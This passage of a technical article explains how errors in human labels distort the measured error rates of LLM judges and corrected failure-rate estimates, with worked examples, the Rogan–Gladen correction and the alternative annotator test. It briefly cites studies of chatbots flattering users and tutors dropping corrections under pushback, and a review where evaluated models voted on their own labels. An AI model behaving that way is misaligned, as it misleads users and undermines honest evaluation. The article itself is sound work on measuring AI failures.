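The corrected rate belongs in the report even when it is negative. Lee and colleagues' published code replaces negative estimates with zero, which is sensible for a headline figure but hides a useful warning. A negative estimate means the judge flagged fewer outputs than its measured false positive rate alone would produce. Either the validation sample was too small to measure that rate reliably, or its acceptable outputs were harder to judge than those in real traffic.

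## When the human labels contain errors

The calculations so far have treated every human label as correct. Lee and colleagues do the same when they estimate a judge's error rates from human evaluations. But annotators misread rules and overlook things, and even specialists often disagree. Foody's *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (2023) cites disagreement among experts of up to 25% in medical research and about 30% in remote sensing.

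Errors in the human labels can make a perfect judge look poor. Suppose the judge flags all 100 failures in 10,000 outputs and nothing else, while the humans miss 10% of the failures and wrongly flag 1% of the other 9,900 outputs.

| | Judge flags it | Judge does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans label it a failure** | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| **Humans label it sound** | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
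| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The judge and the humans agree on 98.9% of outputs, and kappa is 0.62. All 109 disagreements are human mistakes, but anyone who takes the human labels as the truth will count them as the judge's errors. The judge's apparent sensitivity is 90/189, or 48%, and its apparent specificity is 99.9%. A developer who saw these figures might adjust the judge until it flagged more of the 99 sound outputs that the humans wrongly labeled as failures.

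With those apparent error rates and the judge's flagged rate of 1%, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives

(0.01 + 0.99898 − 1) / (0.47619 + 0.99898 − 1) = 0.0189

The judge's raw rate was exactly right, and the correction has nearly doubled it, to 1.89%. That is the rate the humans would report.

### Why the correction returns the humans' rate

The correction starts by splitting the judge's flags between failures and sound outputs. Here the split follows the human labels instead of the truth. If r is the share of outputs that humans label as failures, and Se′ and Sp′ are the judge's apparent sensitivity and specificity, then

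q = r·Se′ + (1 − r)(1 − Sp′)

This is the earlier equation with r in place of π, so solving it gives r. The result is the same for a good judge and a bad one, as long as the apparent J isn't zero. Counting the failures the humans labeled, reweighting a sample drawn by verdict, and using prediction-powered inference would also give 1.89% on average, because they rely on the same labels.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive the gap between the humans' rate and the true one. For failures, it is

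r − π = (1 − π) × (human false alarm rate) − π × (human miss rate)

In the example, that is 0.0099 − 0.0010, or 0.89 percentage points. Human false alarms matter far more than human misses here, for the same reason that a judge's do.

The correction may not even give the humans' rate if the developer applies it to new traffic. Suppose a later model fails 3% of the time. The perfect judge flags 3% of its outputs and humans would flag 3.67%, but the correction with the old apparent error rates gives 6.1%. The judge's apparent sensitivity was low because more than half of the outputs that humans flagged were sound. At a failure rate of 3%, most of the outputs that humans flag are real failures, and the apparent sensitivity would be 74%. Foody points out that sensitivity and specificity, which are usually independent of the base rate, depend on it when the reference labels are wrong. Their usual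 independence is the main reason for using Rogan–Gladen on new traffic.

Someone who knows the humans' own error rates can use the same formula to correct the failure rate calculated from the human labels. In the example, it gives (0.0189 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 1%. Choi and colleagues show that the judge's true error rates can then be recovered too, provided that the judge and humans make their mistakes independently. Medical researchers have similar methods. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two methods that also require the reference standard's sensitivity and specificity. With a single human label per output and no other information about how often the humans are wrong, the true failure rate generally can't be recovered.

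### Misses that judge and humans share

A judge can also look much better than it is if it makes the same mistakes as the humans. Suppose that 50 of the 100 failures are obvious and 50 are subtle, such as invented citations that look plausible. The humans catch all the obvious failures, miss all the subtle ones and never flag a sound output. One judge also misses all the subtle failures, catches 45 of the obvious ones and raises 10 false alarms. The table compares this judge with a perfect one on the same outputs.

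| | Judge with the humans' blind spot | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the humans | 99.85% | 99.5% |
| Kappa | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Apparent precision | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| True sensitivity | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Flagged rate (true rate 1%) | 0.55% | 1% |
| Rate after the Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A developer who chose a judge by agreement or kappa would pick the one that misses more than half of the failures. Half of the perfect judge's flags would look like false alarms because the humans overlooked those failures. After the correction, both judges' estimates equal the failure rate in the human labels, which is half the true rate.

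Foody simulated both independent and shared human errors with a classifier whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80. When 10% of cases are positive and the reference labels are wrong for 10% of each class, Foody's method gives an apparent sensitivity of 0.50 if the errors are independent and 0.94 if the classifier repeats every error in the reference labels. Foody also simulated shared errors with a classifier no better than a coin toss and reference labels that are wrong 30% of the time. On balanced data, the classifier's apparent Matthews correlation works out to 0.60, although its true value is zero.

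Shared errors are common among judge models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, used two models to judge whether AI tutors stop correcting a student who pushes back. They reviewed all 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and a random 100 on which they agreed. Among those 100, they changed 10 verdicts from pass to failure, all of which they would have missed by reviewing only the disagreements. A model and a person may share fewer errors than two models do, but their agreement can't show how many errors they share.

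### Agreeing as well as another human would

Researchers often accept that human labels are imperfect and argue that a judge is good enough if it agrees with humans about as well as they agree with one another. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, use this argument for a benchmark of undesirable social behaviour in chatbots, such as flattering users or claiming to have human experiences. Claude Opus 4.6 judged replies from 26 models, and six people working in pairs labelled 90 replies to check it. The judge agreed with them in 86.7% of comparisons (kappa 0.71), and the two members of a pair agreed on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). Huang and colleagues conclude that the judge is about as consistent with humans as they are with each other.

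This comparison tests whether the judge disagrees with a person more often than a second person would, which is useful evidence of whether the judge can apply the rule. But the error in a flagged rate depends on how far the disagreements cancel out. If two judges disagree with humans equally often, one can still flag more cases than humans do while the other flags fewer.

Huang and colleagues had a second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score the same replies. It also agreed with the six people 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.72. Yet for replies from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the violation rate was 64.0% with Claude as the judge and 53.2% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one of these rates must be wrong by more than five points, and the agreement figures give no reason to prefer either. Huang and colleagues report this difference and warn against comparing rates from different judges. Their ranking of the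 models is much more secure, because it hardly changed with the judge.

Pooling the results also hid the judge's weakness on flattery. In a follow-up with 20 replies for each type of behaviour, pairs of humans agreed on 90% of the flattery labels, but the judge agreed with humans on only 70%. The labellers also belonged to the research group, which had refined the judge's instructions until Claude's verdicts matched the group's own reading of the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect a reading that outsiders wouldn't share.

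When failures are rare, a judge that never flags anything can agree with humans as often as they agree with each other. In the first example, two annotators working independently would agree on 97.9% of outputs, and this judge would agree with either of them on 98.1%. Kappa would reveal the problem, since it would be zero for this judge and 0.42 for the two humans. But a judge with the same error rates as the humans would match them on both agreement and kappa, and its estimated failure rate would still be 1.89% when the true rate is 1%.

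A fair comparison also has to measure judge–human agreement in the same way as agreement among humans. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), five people checked 30 judged responses for historical revisionism. Agreement among the five had a Gwet's AC1 of 0.560, while agreement between the judges' majority verdict and the human majority had an AC1 of 0.724. The paper concludes that the judges are "at least as consistent as human annotators". But a majority vote is less noisy than one person's label, so it is easier to agree with. If five people each label 80% of outputs correctly and independently, two of them agree 68% of the time. A sixth person with the same accuracy would agree with the majority 76.5% of the time.

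Low agreement among humans makes any comparison with them hard to interpret. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three judge models scored how comprehensive a model's legal reasoning was. Agreement was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the humans, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each judge's scores correlated weakly with the humans' average, at 0.16 to 0.33, and the paper warns against replacing humans with a judge. The warning is sensible, but the average of three such inconsistent raters is so noisy that even a perfect judge might correlate with it at only about 0.5.

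### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the human–human comparison into a formal procedure that needs at least three annotators and roughly 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out.
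2. Count how often the judge does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge.
3. Test whether the judge's figure is higher than the person's minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with an adjustment for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

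This is fairer than comparing the judge with a majority vote and each human with other individuals, because the judge and the person left out are measured against the same people. Calderon and colleagues say they are testing whether a model can replace an annotator. They treat estimating a quantity from the model's labels as a separate problem and refer readers to correction methods for it.

Passing the test would be weak evidence that a judge estimates the rate of rare failures accurately. Suppose three experts label 100 outputs without error, one output is a failure, and the judge labels all 100 as successes. The judge ties with each expert on 99 outputs and loses on one. With the suggested allowance of 0.2, it easily passes the test. It would still pass if 10 of the 100 outputs were failures and it missed all 10.

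Calderon and colleagues found a similar imbalance in scores for the factual consistency of summaries, where humans gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral, a small open model, passed their test because it also gave mostly top scores, while the other models gave them only about 30% of the time. They propose reweighting the items when labels are this unbalanced, which can make rare failures count for more but doesn't help if the annotators missed them. They also prove that the best possible judge under their test always reproduces the annotators' majority label. If most annotators overlook a subtle kind of failure, a judge has to overlook it too to get the highest score.

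### When human judgement defines the failure

A defender of human labels could reply that some failures are purely matters of opinion. Whether a citation exists doesn't depend on what annotators think, but whether a compliment is excessive may depend almost entirely on people's opinions. If a developer defines a failure as a reply that a particular panel would call flattering, then the panel's rate is the true failure rate, and a correction that returns that rate is accurate.

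*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* draws a similar distinction in dentistry. Experts' readings of an X-ray are an adequate reference if the developer claims that a model finds what experts see on that X-ray, but not if the developer claims that it detects the disease. Likewise, a panel's labels directly support an AI developer's claim that "our panel would call 2% of replies misleading", but not the claim that "2% of replies mislead users".

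A failure rate defined by a panel also depends on the rule for combining the members' labels. Suppose three people label 1,000 outputs. All three flag five of them, exactly two people flag another seven, and only one person flags another 18. The failure rate is 0.5% if all three must agree, 1.2% by majority and 3.0% if one person is enough. None of these rates is a mistake, so a report should name the panel and the rule and give each member's own rate. In Ríos-García and colleagues' study, the wide spread between the three experts' rejection rates is more informative than any average of them.

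Panel members can still make mistakes by their own standards, for example by skipping a paragraph or misreading the rule. Reproducing the panel's rate with the judge still requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity relative to the panel. When no accepted reference standard exists, the FDA recommends calling these figures "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", although the calculations are the same. The FDA warns that "Two tests could agree and both be wrong."

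### Getting better reference labels

Several labels per output can remove most human errors if the errors are independent. Suppose three people with the error rates from the first example label every output, and the majority decides. The majority misses 2.8% of failures instead of 10%, and wrongly flags 0.03% of sound outputs instead of 1%. The reported failure rate falls from 1.89% to 1.00%, almost exactly the true rate. But all three might mislabel some of the same outputs, perhaps because the rule is ambiguous. If half of each person's false alarms are on such outputs, the majority still reports about 1.5%, and if all three make exactly the same mistakes, the extra labels don't change the reported rate at all.

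Three independent labels can also be used to estimate the error rates. The labels form eight possible patterns, whose frequencies are enough in principle to solve for the failure rate and each person's two error rates. However, solving for these rates uses all the information in the frequencies, leaving none to check whether the errors were independent.

Experts can settle difficult cases if they know the answers better than the original annotators and receive the right cases to review. In the first example, an expert who reviewed the 109 disagreements would find every human mistake, because the judge made none. In the blind-spot example, reviewing the 15 disagreements would leave all 50 shared misses uncorrected. OpenAI's review of its factuality grader has this limitation, because inspecting disagreements can show whether the grader or the annotators were right, but not how many errors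 both missed.

The FDA describes a better design for this situation, in which an expert checks all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, and the estimates are then adjusted for how the checked cases were chosen. Shared misses may still be hard to find. To find five of them, an expert would have to read about 1,000 of the 9,940 outputs that both the humans and the blind-spot judge passed.

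Annotators and experts should also work without seeing the judge's verdict, or they may copy its mistakes. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes a review that was not blind. Two people re-examined disputed hallucination labels and could see the explanations of the two models under evaluation. If they couldn't agree, a majority of five votes decided the label. Two of those votes came from the models, so a model could help decide that its own answer was correct.

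*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a more independent check of whether label errors explained the gap between two judges, JEV and GPT-6 Astra. Without seeing the benchmark's labels, a person reviewed the items that either judge had got wrong according to the benchmark, plus a control sample that both had got right. On one benchmark, the person sided with GPT-6 on 57 of 69 disagreements and with JEV on one. After this review, the gap between the judges grew from 14.6 to 16.0 percentage points, so mistaken labels had not created it. A blinded reviewer can't copy an answer but can still independently believe the same plausible falsehood as the judge.

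The most direct way to measure human error is to mix items with known answers into the set that annotators label. For example, a developer might insert invented citations into some replies and confirm that every citation in others is real. The annotators' error rates on these items apply to ordinary outputs only if both are equally hard to label, and planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. This method works much better for factual failures than for flattery, where the "known" answer would be another person's opinion.

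When failures are rare, correcting the estimated rate also requires many outputs known to be sound. If the humans in the first example wrongly flagged 10 of 1,000 such outputs, the 95% interval for their false alarm rate would be about 0.5% to 1.8%. Correcting their reported 1.89% would then give a failure rate between about 0.1% and 1.6%, even if their sensitivity were known exactly. A smaller set can still show whether several annotators get the same items wrong, and therefore whether a majority vote is likely to help. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to check this in panels of AI judges.
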